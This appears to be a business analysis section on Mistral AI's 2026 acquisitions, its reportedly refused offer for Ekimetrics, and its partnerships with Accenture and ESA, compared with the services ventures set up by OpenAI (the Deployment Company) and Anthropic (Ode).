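In October Mistral bought New Material, a studio that designs software. FrenchWeb reported on 16 October that the studio had announced the acquisition, and counted it as Mistral's fourth known acquisition of the year. Neither the price nor the number of staff is public.

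New Material claims six years of experience in industries including cars, retail, law and healthcare. Its team was to form a new unit at Mistral, called Solutions Design, which would design and build tools with clients. The unit would also tell Mistral's product developers what clients need.

The studio specialises in fitting the software to the person who uses it. A mechanic and a lawyer might rely on the same model but need very different tools. The mechanic may want a diagram readable from across the workshop, with large buttons for greasy fingers, while the lawyer wants to see two versions of a contract side by side. Skilled people have to spend a good deal of time watching both of them work before deciding what to build.

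Of the five purchases, New Material is the most similar to Ekimetrics. Both companies depend on staff who learn how a client works and then build something for it. But a design studio cannot replace Ekimetrics's data scientists, so the October purchase did not give Mistral what it had reportedly tried to buy in January.

### SkipLabs

SkipLabs, a French start-up with six employees, specialises in programming languages and tools that find errors in code. Julien Verlaguet, a former Meta engineer, founded it. Its staff formed a new Mistral team called Language, as Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* reported on 6 November 2026. The price is not known.

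Mistral wants the team to develop ways to check code that AI agents write. Suppose an agent is building a booking system that stores each customer's age as a number, but writes code that supplies the word "forty" instead. A type checker, a program that compares the kinds of data each part of the code expects and receives, can spot the mismatch before anyone runs the system. A human programmer can usually work out what a vague error message means, but Le Monde Informatique explains that an agent needs more precise information to correct the code by itself.

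The checks also have to be fast, because an agent may need them hundreds of times during one task. SkipLabs has worked on incremental computing, which updates only the results that a change affects. If an agent changes one function in a program of 10,000, and 30 others use that function, a full check might take 100 seconds, while checking only those 31 functions would take about a third of a second. Over 200 checks, the agent would wait about a minute instead of five and a half hours.

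Type checks find only some errors. Code that charges a customer sales tax twice can pass all of them, because the wrong total still has the correct type. Catching that mistake requires a test that compares the result with the correct bill, or a person who knows what the bill should be.

SkipLabs had already made an agent called Skipper, which writes an application's server-side code from instructions in ordinary language and has built-in type checking. It had also developed Skip, an open-source framework for programs that update their results as their data changes. Mistral did not say which of its products would use this work or when. Vibe is a likely candidate, since Mistral had presented it in May as able to handle long coding tasks.

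Better checking could also reduce the number of engineers Mistral needs for each installation, because an agent that reliably corrected its own mistakes could write more of the software that connects a model to a client's systems. Mistral's service work would then earn a better margin, but the company would still need staff like Ekimetrics's to work out with the client what to build.

SkipLabs was Mistral's latest known purchase as of early December.

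### Comparison with Ekimetrics

Ekimetrics was many times larger than any purchase whose headcount is known:

| Company | Staff | Main work | Reported price or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | 16, including founders | Cloud software | About €24m |
| Emmi AI | More than 30 | Models of physical processes | €300m to €330m |
| Pimento | Not public | Software for making adverts | €12.7m |
| New Material | Not public | Designing and building clients' tools | Not public |
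| SkipLabs | 6 | Tools for checking code | Not public |
| Ekimetrics (refused) | About 500 | Data science and AI projects for clients | Not public |

Pimento must have been small too. Judging by its income and loss, it spent roughly €1.4 million in 2025, which would pay for fewer than twenty people in Paris even if it had no other costs.

Mistral can absorb small teams easily, giving six engineers a new name and a manager within days. A company as large and long-established as Ekimetrics would probably have continued as a separate division for years, and its staff would have had to keep serving their existing clients. In an acquihire, the buyer can close the old business and put everyone on new work, and Mistral may well do this with Pimento's advertising software. Doing the same with Ekimetrics would have meant losing the client contracts that made it valuable. The purchase would therefore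 have done little at first to relieve a shortage of engineers on Mistral's own projects.

The prices of the small deals are also a poor guide to what Mistral might have offered for Ekimetrics. A firm of 500 people would cost about €760 million at Koyeb's €1.5 million per person, and close to €5 billion at Emmi's rate. A buyer can justify such rates for a few specialists whose software it can sell to all its clients. Services firms lack that advantage, so buyers usually value them on their revenue or profit.

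The five small purchases include only deals that the sellers accepted, so they do not prove that Mistral preferred small companies. Mistral may have approached other large firms, but the public would know only if someone talked, as Le Figaro's source did about Ekimetrics. Small start-ups are also easier to buy. Pimento was losing money and Emmi needed computing power, while Ekimetrics had long funded its own growth.

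Mistral probably didn't buy Pimento as a substitute for Ekimetrics, a larger company whose main field is also marketing. No published report is known to connect the two deals. Pimento makes adverts and Ekimetrics measures their effect, which requires different skills, and Mistral put Pimento's team to work on Vibe. Bpifrance backed both companies, but it supports so many that this is very weak evidence of a connection.

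Mistral could also add people by hiring. It grew from 200 employees in March 2025 to 1,000 in May 2026, about 57 a month, so the three purchases with known headcounts brought in roughly as many people as an average month of growth. At that pace, Mistral could add another 500 employees in about nine months without buying a services firm. But most of those recruits would not bring Ekimetrics's clients, and few would have spent years working together on projects for large companies.

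## Partnership as an alternative to purchase

Mistral can also have other companies' engineers install its models without employing them, and it was doing so long before Mensch reportedly tried to buy Ekimetrics. Capgemini (2024), a French systems integrator, announced an alliance with Mistral in February 2024. By October 2025 Mistral was recruiting a manager for such relationships, and the job advert, Mistral AI's *Director of Systems Integrators*, described the post as the company's first of that kind. Another advert, Mistral AI's *Partner Manager SI*, sought someone to lead alliances with regional integrators and with specialist consulting firms that build AI systems, a description that would fit Ekimetrics.

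### Forms of partnership

"A closer partnership" can range from an informal agreement to part-ownership. Le Figaro's source did not say which form Mistral and Ekimetrics were discussing.

| Form | Who pays whom | Who controls the client relationship | How easily either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nobody | Each company keeps its own clients | At any time, usually without penalty |
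| Resale agreement | The client pays the services firm, which pays the model maker | The services firm | After a notice period, though existing clients still need support |
| Joint teams and products | The client pays one or both partners, which divide the income by contract | Usually the partner that signed the client | Slowly, because of unfinished projects and shared code |
| Minority shareholding | The investor pays the company or its existing shareholders | The shareholding alone changes nothing | Only by finding a buyer for the shares |

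Two parties that have not yet agreed on terms can use a letter of intent to set out what they hope to do. Some clauses can still bind them, such as a promise to keep information confidential or to negotiate with nobody else for a few weeks.

Under a resale agreement, a services firm might buy a one-year licence from Mistral for €200,000, sell it to a client for €250,000 and charge another €400,000 for installation. If it makes a 30% margin on the installation, it earns €120,000 once from that work and €50,000 a year from the licence. The client deals only with the services firm, so Mistral may never meet the people who use its model. If the firm recommends a competitor's model when the licence runs out, Mistral may only find out when the payments stop.

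Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets partners resell Bedrock, its service for using models from many developers. A services firm can also work with a model without reselling it. Inetum, for example, used Microsoft's cloud marketplace to advertise a four-week installation of Mistral's models under the title *Azure AI/ Gen AI*. Microsoft supplies the models in such a case, so the installer may not need a contract with Mistral.

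Joint teams need a more detailed contract because the partners must settle who owns and who repairs the code they write together. Sometimes the model maker becomes the services firm's client. The AI services firm deepsense.ai reports in *Enterprise AI Delivery Backed by Proven Partnerships* that it built parts of an Anthropic product for the life sciences at Anthropic's request. The firm also claims to learn early about its partners' plans, which helps it advise clients who are about to spend a year building on a model.

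A minority shareholder may get a seat on the company's board but usually cannot outvote the founders. ASML is one such shareholder in Mistral. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) lists ASML among Mistral's partners or clients, and Mensch told the Assemblée nationale committee that Mistral works for it. ASML could stop using Mistral's products when a contract ended and still keep its shares. A minority stake in a services firm would have a similar weakness for Mistral, because the firm could keep recommending other companies' models and Mistral would only receive its share of the profit.

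Any of these agreements except the vaguest letter can include exclusivity, such as a promise by the services firm not to install competing models. The firm would want a lot of money for that, since it would have to turn away clients who preferred another supplier.

### The Accenture agreement

On 26 February 2026, weeks after the reported offer to Ekimetrics, Accenture and Mistral AI announced a multi-year collaboration to develop AI systems and sell them to companies in Europe and elsewhere. Mistral supplies the models and products, while Accenture designs the systems, installs them and helps clients reorganise their work, according to Consultancy.eu's *Accenture and Mistral AI join forces for sovereign AI in Europe* (2026). Accenture's part is much like the work Ekimetrics does, but Accenture is much larger, with about 784,000 employees.

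Accenture also agreed to become a Mistral customer and give its staff Mistral's products, including Studio. This brings Mistral some revenue even if the two companies never win a client together. It should also make Accenture better at selling the products, since consultants who have built an agent in Studio for their own work can more easily set one up for a client.

The formal training and certificates in the announcement are for clients' employees, who are meant to learn to install, adapt and run Mistral's models. This suits Mistral more than it suits Accenture, because a client that can manage the system itself keeps paying for the model but needs fewer consultants. Neither company announced how many people it planned to train.

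Mistral AI and Accenture did not disclose the financial terms or length of their agreement, as TechBriefly's *mistral ai lands major accenture deal for custom business solutions* (2026) noted. They did not promise exclusivity in their announcement, and each works with the other's competitors. Accenture has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while the partner list in Mistral AI's *Partnering with Mistral* includes Capgemini and IBM.

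No figures are public for the clients, revenue or certificates the agreement has produced. Three weeks after signing it, Accenture forecast that its work with newer AI and data partners would more than double. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir as examples. Mistral's absence from a list of three proves little, especially so early, but it is consistent with the relative size of the businesses. Accenture had just reported quarterly revenue of $18 billion, or $72 billion a year at that rate. Even if all of Mistral's revenue of about $400 million had come through Accenture, it would have been only about half a percent of Accenture's sales. Mistral therefore has much more to gain from the partnership than Accenture would lose if it failed.

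### The letter of intent with the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has made a much looser agreement with Mistral. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, and Mensch signed a letter of intent in Paris on 16 September 2026, as ESA (2026) announced a week later. The letter provides a framework for exploring how ESA could use Mistral's models, cloud infrastructure and technical skills. Possible uses include analysing satellite observations of the Earth, helping engineers find information and automating repetitive tasks. ESA and Mistral will also examine how to run AI securely on European infrastructure.

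A few meetings and a report could satisfy an agreement to explore and examine. ESA announced no budget, deadline or product that Mistral has to deliver. A contract might instead pay Mistral €2 million to deliver, by June, a tool that finds burnt forest in satellite images with a minimum accuracy on test images. ESA could refuse to pay if the tool missed too many burnt areas. As a public body, ESA also generally has to invite competing bids before it awards a large contract, so it can't promise much in a letter to one company.

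ESA lists two existing projects that involve Mistral. Orbit is a secure AI assistant for engineers, and EVE, which ESA's research laboratory developed with European partners, supports work in Earth observation and Earth science. These projects are better evidence of a working relationship than the letter of intent. They also came before it, so ESA and Mistral evidently did not need the letter to work together.

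ESA has signed similar letters with other companies. ESA's *The European Space Agency and Dassault Aviation paving the way* (2025) describes one with the French aircraft maker that records a shared interest in a closer relationship, particularly on orbital vehicles. Such a letter makes it easier for staff on both sides to spend time on a project, because they know their chief executives want it. The company can also mention a respected partner to other customers, which may help Mistral more than it helps an established aircraft maker.

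Mistral's partnerships with large manufacturers can be just as hard to assess. When Mistral presented its work with EDF, BMW and Airbus in May, ActuIA noted that the announcements included little financial information. Mistral AI says the Airbus partnership will extend to commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space, but the range of divisions doesn't indicate how much any of them will spend.

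### Owning compared with partnering

An owner can decide what a services firm's staff work on. Suppose a bank needs its contract tool before a new law takes effect in September, and the project is running late. If Mistral owned the services firm, it could move six data scientists to the project. If the firm were only a partner, Mistral would have to ask for them, and they might be busy with a more profitable job, possibly installing OpenAI's models.

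Quality is a stronger reason to own the firm. If an engineer connects the bank's tool to an outdated archive, the lawyers will get wrong answers and will probably blame Mistral's model. As the owner, Mistral could choose whom to hire and refuse to launch the tool until someone had checked it. With a partner, it would have to rely on training, certificates and the contract. As the owner, it could also require the firm's staff to pass on what they learn from clients.

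After buying Ekimetrics, Mistral would have to pay the firm's employees whether or not they had work. If 500 employees cost €90,000 each per year, the total would be €45 million, and €4.5 million of that would earn nothing if a tenth of them were between projects. A partner would bear that risk. It would also keep the service revenue, so Mistral's margin would not fall as it would after a purchase.

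Partners also reach clients that Mistral would struggle to reach alone. Mensch told the committee that selling across Europe requires about twenty languages and knowledge of 27 sets of national rules, and that he had signed hundreds of documents to open offices in about ten countries. Accenture already has people in those markets. Companies that use Microsoft's cloud can choose a Mistral model from the same catalogue as competing models. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft and Mistral to Boost European Sovereign AI* reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had added Mistral Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents.

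The main drawback of partnership for Mistral is that partners can also sell its competitors' models. deepsense.ai is an official partner of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud. McKinsey has 19 technology alliances and avoids depending on one supplier because the technology changes so quickly. That policy is sensible for a consultancy, since it can recommend a better model soon after one appears.

Partnership also lets a services firm's founders keep their company. Mensch seems to understand the appeal, since he told the committee in May that Mistral turns down buyers and that a company that gets bought has in a way failed. He was arguing mainly against selling European start-ups to American companies, but Ekimetrics's founders could have made the same argument when Mistral reportedly tried to buy their firm four months earlier.

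Mistral can combine the two approaches by employing enough people to handle its most difficult projects and letting partners repeat the solutions for other clients. It did roughly this in 2026, when it signed the Accenture agreement and later bought New Material. Dividing the work this way makes better use of a small in-house team than having the same engineers repeatedly install a familiar tool.

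### Channel conflict

A supplier that sells through partners can end up competing with them for the same clients, which is called channel conflict. Mistral already faces this, because a company that wants a Mistral model for its legal department can hire Accenture or ask Mistral to send its own engineers.

Buying Ekimetrics would have made the conflict worse. Suppose Accenture finds a retailer that wants to forecast its sales and tells Mistral about the project to agree on a licence price. Mistral would then have a reason to pass the retailer's name to its own data scientists, or to offer the retailer a cheaper licence if it hired them. Even if Mistral never did either, Accenture's salespeople might worry that it would and suggest a competitor's model next time.

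If Mistral had bought Ekimetrics, Accenture would probably have kept selling Mistral's models to clients who asked for them, but it would have had less reason to promote them to clients with no preference. The effect would have been strongest in marketing, where Accenture has a large business, Accenture Song. In other areas, a firm of 500 people would have been too small to matter much to Accenture. Mistral was already sending engineers to clients when the two companies signed their agreement, so Accenture evidently tolerates some competition from a supplier.

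The possible loss depends on how many people Accenture assigns to Mistral projects, which is not public. If it were one employee in a thousand, that would be 784 people, more than Ekimetrics's entire staff. Accenture would have to move almost two-thirds of them to other suppliers' models to offset the 500 people Mistral would have gained. If it were one in a hundred, or 7,840 people, moving about 6% would be enough. Buying a services firm is therefore riskier for a model maker whose partners already bring in a lot of business. In January 2026 Mistral had not yet announced the Accenture agreement, although the two companies were probably negotiating it.

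Suppliers can reduce the conflict by letting a partner register a client it has found and promising not to compete for that client's project. They can also limit their own services firm to certain industries. Both rules work only if partners believe the supplier will follow them even when a €10 million contract is at stake.

### Ekimetrics's existing suppliers

Ekimetrics has not made public how it chooses a model for a client, but some of its suppliers are known. In May 2025 its website listed a data analytics specialisation from Google Cloud and a Microsoft award for sustainability partner of the year, but no partnership with a company that mainly makes AI models, such as Mistral or OpenAI. In an older leaflet on a Microsoft website, Ekimetrics said its systems used Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In job adverts from December 2025 on the recruitment site Taffin, it welcomed certificates from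 Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Employers often list all three, so the adverts are weak evidence by themselves, but together with the awards they suggest that Ekimetrics works with whichever cloud the client already uses.

Its website also called Ekimetrics a Google Measurement Partner. Google sells online adverts, and Ekimetrics tells advertisers whether such adverts are worth the money. Ekimetrics evidently thinks it can partner with a supplier and still give impartial advice about that supplier's products. A partnership with Mistral would raise the same question of impartiality about its advice on AI models, but Mistral, unlike an owner, could not appoint Ekimetrics's managers or set their sales targets.

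Ekimetrics may not need an agreement with Mistral to use its models, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google Cloud are Mistral partners and Microsoft already sells the models on Azure. A closer partnership would have to give Ekimetrics something a cloud provider can't, such as introductions to Mistral's clients or help from Mistral's researchers on a difficult project.

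## How OpenAI and Anthropic provide service work to companies

In May 2026, four months after Mensch's reported offer to Ekimetrics, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a separate company to install AI systems for business clients. Within three weeks, each had arranged to buy an AI services firm. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept working with Accenture, Capgemini and other large consultancies, which now competed with their own suppliers.

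### OpenAI's own engineers

OpenAI was already sending forward-deployed engineers to clients before it created its new services company. Arnaud Fournier, the new company's technology chief, had led a team of more than 100 of them, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Usually one to five engineers work with a client for a few months to several years.

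At the Spanish bank BBVA, an OpenAI engineer helped rebuild a tool for analysing credit risk after the bank's own team had spent months on it. The new version included AI agents that check the work of other agents. For example, one agent might copy the figure for a borrower's debts from its accounts, and another might check it against the original page and send it back if the two differ. BBVA reported that accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

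That cut the error rate by at least half, but the tool is still wrong one time in five, so a loan officer needs to check its answers. BBVA is also a founding partner of OpenAI's services company, so it has an interest in describing the work favourably.

### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI owns most of it and controls it. The other 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. The new company plans to spend the money on expanding and buying other firms.

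The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* puts the venture's value at $10 billion. If that figure includes the new investment, the outside investors own about 40% and OpenAI has a comfortable majority.

Those investors may be taking less risk than ordinary shareholders. Chatly's *OpenAI Launches OpenAI Deployment Company That Brings $4 Billion Push* cites an Axios report that they have a guaranteed return of at least 17.5%, with a cap on their profits. If the guarantee is annual, it comes to $700 million a year on $4 billion. At a 30% gross margin, the company would need $2.3 billion of revenue a year to cover it. Even with 500 engineers, each would have to bring in more than $4.6 million, far more than consultants normally earn for their firms. OpenAI would have to pay part of the return from its other business, which makes sense only if it expects installations to greatly increase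 sales of model use. This evidence is second-hand, though, and the guarantee would be much easier to cover if 17.5% were the total return over several years.

The work resembles Mistral's. OpenAI says the engineers connect its models to the client's data and tools. It has not announced a ban on competing models, but a company that OpenAI controls has little reason to recommend them.

To staff the Deployment Company, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro's clients include Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. That deal would bring the Deployment Company's number of forward-deployed engineers into the "hundreds", according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Some of OpenAI's existing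 engineers were also due to move to the Deployment Company temporarily, so part of its growth comes from staff moving within the group.

赵 relayed that after the Northslope announcement, the Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients and was giving priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI. BBVA's improvement came from OpenAI's earlier team, not from the new company.

### Ode, the company backed by Anthropic

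On 4 May, a week before OpenAI announced its venture, Anthropic announced its own with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the intended clients as mid-sized organisations, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, which lack the staff to install advanced AI themselves. It gives the example of a group of medical practices whose doctors lose hours each day to notes and insurance approvals. Engineers would sit down with the doctors and IT staff, then build tools that fit the way they already work.

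The venture took the name Ode in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describe it as a standalone company built around engineers from Anthropic and the staff of Fractional AI, a San Francisco services firm it bought in May.

The investors committed $1.5 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). The three lead partners, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, each committed around $300 million, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post drawing on the Wall Street Journal. If ownership is proportional to investment, each holds about 20% of Ode and none controls it alone, but the shareholdings are not public. Anthropic has influence whatever its stake, because Ode relies on its engineers and Claude models.

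*Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ode's engineers start with Claude and turn to competing models where Claude doesn't fit. A client could therefore end up with a Google model installed by a company that Anthropic part-owns. When two models are about equally good, though, Ode's engineers will probably choose Claude.

Ode had roughly 100 engineers before it bought Casper Studios, its second consultancy, in August. Parekh gives a figure of about 160 later that month. Casper's staff may explain some of the increase, but the two counts may also include different jobs.

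### What Ode's clients pay for and keep

The most detailed account of Ode's business is an article in The Information. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) summarises it, but AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so its figures need some caution. According to the summary, Ode had several dozen clients in November. Most paid a fixed fee for a custom tool, kept the software and could resell it without paying Ode more. Fewer than 10% paid bonuses based on results, a share Ode wants to increase.

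One client, LogicGate, sells software for managing risk and legal compliance. It paid Ode a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. If the fee had depended on that result, and LogicGate had also hired three more people for its setup team or signed up simpler customers that quarter, the two companies would have had to agree on how much of the reduction was due to the agent.

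Ode deals with this by first collecting data and then negotiating the bonus, after the client has already signed. In its advertising work, Ekimetrics also works out how much of a change comes from one cause among several. That experience should make it easier for a services firm to charge by results, which makes Ekimetrics a more useful target for a model maker than its marketing work first suggests.

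LogicGate owns the agent outright and planned to launch it publicly at the end of November. Anthropic's own engineering team, by contrast, tries to keep ownership of the software it designs and license it to the client, but some companies have refused those terms. A client that has paid millions for a tool may not want its competitors to get it, and such refusals limit how much of its client work a supplier can reuse in products. Anthropic can still profit from tools it doesn't own. If LogicGate's agent runs on Claude, every customer who uses it adds to Anthropic's sales.

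### Private equity funds as a source of clients

Private equity funds buy companies, try to raise their profits and sell them some years later. Buyers often set the price as a multiple of EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Suppose a fund owns an accountancy chain with an EBITDA of $20 million and could sell it for ten times that, or $200 million. If a $3 million AI project adds $1 million a year to EBITDA, the sale price rises by $10 million. The chain would need three years to earn back the project's cost, but a fund that sold after one year would get back more than three times what the project cost.

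The funds can also introduce a services firm to many companies at once. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026), this gives OpenAI and Anthropic a ready-made way to sell to companies, especially mid-sized ones without AI specialists. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses.

About half of Ode's clients belong to its investors, including at least six owned by Blackstone. Their owners may have encouraged them to use Ode, so the other half, which could more easily have gone elsewhere, are better evidence of demand. Blackstone's team favours performance bonuses, usually tied to a particular division's EBITDA, but all the Blackstone companies that use Ode still pay fixed fees.

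### The purchases compared with the offer to Ekimetrics

OpenAI's and Anthropic's ventures arranged four purchases of services firms between May and August:

| Firm | Buyer | Announced in 2026 | Main work | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoro | OpenAI Deployment Company | May | AI systems for large companies | About 150 |
| Fractional AI | Ode | May | Custom AI systems | Not public |
| Northslope | OpenAI Deployment Company | July | AI systems for companies | Not public |
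| Casper Studios | Ode | August | Fitting Claude into clients' existing software | Not public |
| Ekimetrics (refused) | Mistral | Not announced; offer reported for January | Data science and AI projects | About 500 |

The buyers did not publish the prices. Ekimetrics is more than three times the size of Tomoro and probably at least five times the size of Fractional, since Ode had only about 100 engineers even after absorbing Fractional. Tomoro dates from 2023 and Fractional from 2024, so their founders had only a few years of client relationships to put at risk, compared with twenty years at Ekimetrics.

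When Fractional was sold, its chief executive, Chris Taylor, and its technology chief, Eddie Siegel, who had founded the company, took the same posts at Ode, a larger company with $1.5 billion in commitments. It is not known how much of Ode they own. But Fractional had to end an 11-month partnership with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the terms.

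Ekimetrics might have feared the same outcome as Fractional, which lost OpenAI as a major supplier once a competitor of OpenAI became an owner. The danger was smaller with Mistral, because Microsoft and Google Cloud, the suppliers whose credentials Ekimetrics displayed, are Mistral's partners and would have had less reason to object than OpenAI did.

An arrangement like Ode's might have suited Ekimetrics's founders better than an ordinary sale. Mistral and a few investment funds could each have taken a minority stake, leaving Bouzige in charge of a better-funded company that could still install other suppliers' models. The founders would have had to give up some control. It is not known whether Mensch proposed anything similar. He couldn't have copied Ode or the Deployment Company, since neither had been announced when he reportedly made the offer.

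### How consultancies responded

Most of the large consultancies responded by working with the new ventures. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey all invested in the Deployment Company. Bain's private equity clients also get priority for projects the two companies carry out together, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI launches AI deployment arm with more than 4B backing*. In August IBM agreed that its own consultants would install OpenAI's products, according to Greiner (2026), *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*.

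Anthropic also kept its consulting partners, which include Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. It says integrators will continue to lead the work for the largest companies while Ode serves smaller ones. That division reduces the conflict between Ode and the partners, but it may not last. Dina quotes Taylor imagining Ode as a "trillion-dollar company someday", and it would be hard to reach that size by serving only smaller clients such as community banks.

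Capgemini has the most complicated position. It has been allied with Mistral since 2024, owns part of OpenAI's services company (the Deployment Company), and has engineers in Anthropic's new training programme. If a retailer asks which model to use, Capgemini can earn fees from installing any of the three suppliers' models. It also stands to gain as an investor if the retailer hires the Deployment Company instead. For a large consultancy, working with all three suppliers is less risky than relying on one.

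The ventures still threaten the consultancies' income. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that advice on adopting technology is a major source of revenue for Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their public statements don't reliably show how worried they are, because a consultancy that needs early access to new models has good reason to complain only in private. The same applies to statements from smaller partners. *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, who runs the technology services firm Innovative Solutions, on building its OpenAI partnership "with confidence".

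OpenAI and Anthropic also need the consultancies, since a few hundred engineers cannot serve every company that wants help. OpenAI is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. In October, Anthropic committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers at clients and partners by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). That would be more than 60 times as many engineers as Ode has. The budget works out to $10,000 per person for a 12-week residency (Millward, *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*, 2026).

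The 10,000 engineers are a target, and the first groups had only just started. About 4,000 people had already completed an earlier Anthropic course called Basecamp, according to *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* (Millward, 2026). Anthropic had also issued more than 175,000 certificates to people at 46,000 companies, fewer than four per company on average. Many of those people probably use Claude only occasionally in their work.

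### Competition in Europe and differences in scale

Anthropic may soon offer this kind of work in Mistral's main market. It plans to set up a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc summarises. The consultancy would be independent, with offices in London and Berlin, and would mainly serve software companies that sell to businesses. The newspaper's sources expected it to open by the end of 2026, and Anthropic and Hg declined to comment.

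Hg already employs around 150 AI specialists to help the companies it owns, and the consultancy would work alongside them. Mistral would still have an advantage with clients that insist on a European supplier, but a German software company that only wants its project finished by spring may care more about which firm has engineers available.

Mistral can't easily match the money behind these ventures. OpenAI's partners put $4 billion into the Deployment Company, more than the €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) that Mistral raised in September for its entire business.

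OpenAI can also add service work with hardly any effect on its overall margin. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A services firm with $100 million in sales would make up 0.2% of the combined total. The same firm would have made up almost a fifth of the combined total at Mistral, which had annualised revenue of just over $400 million in February.
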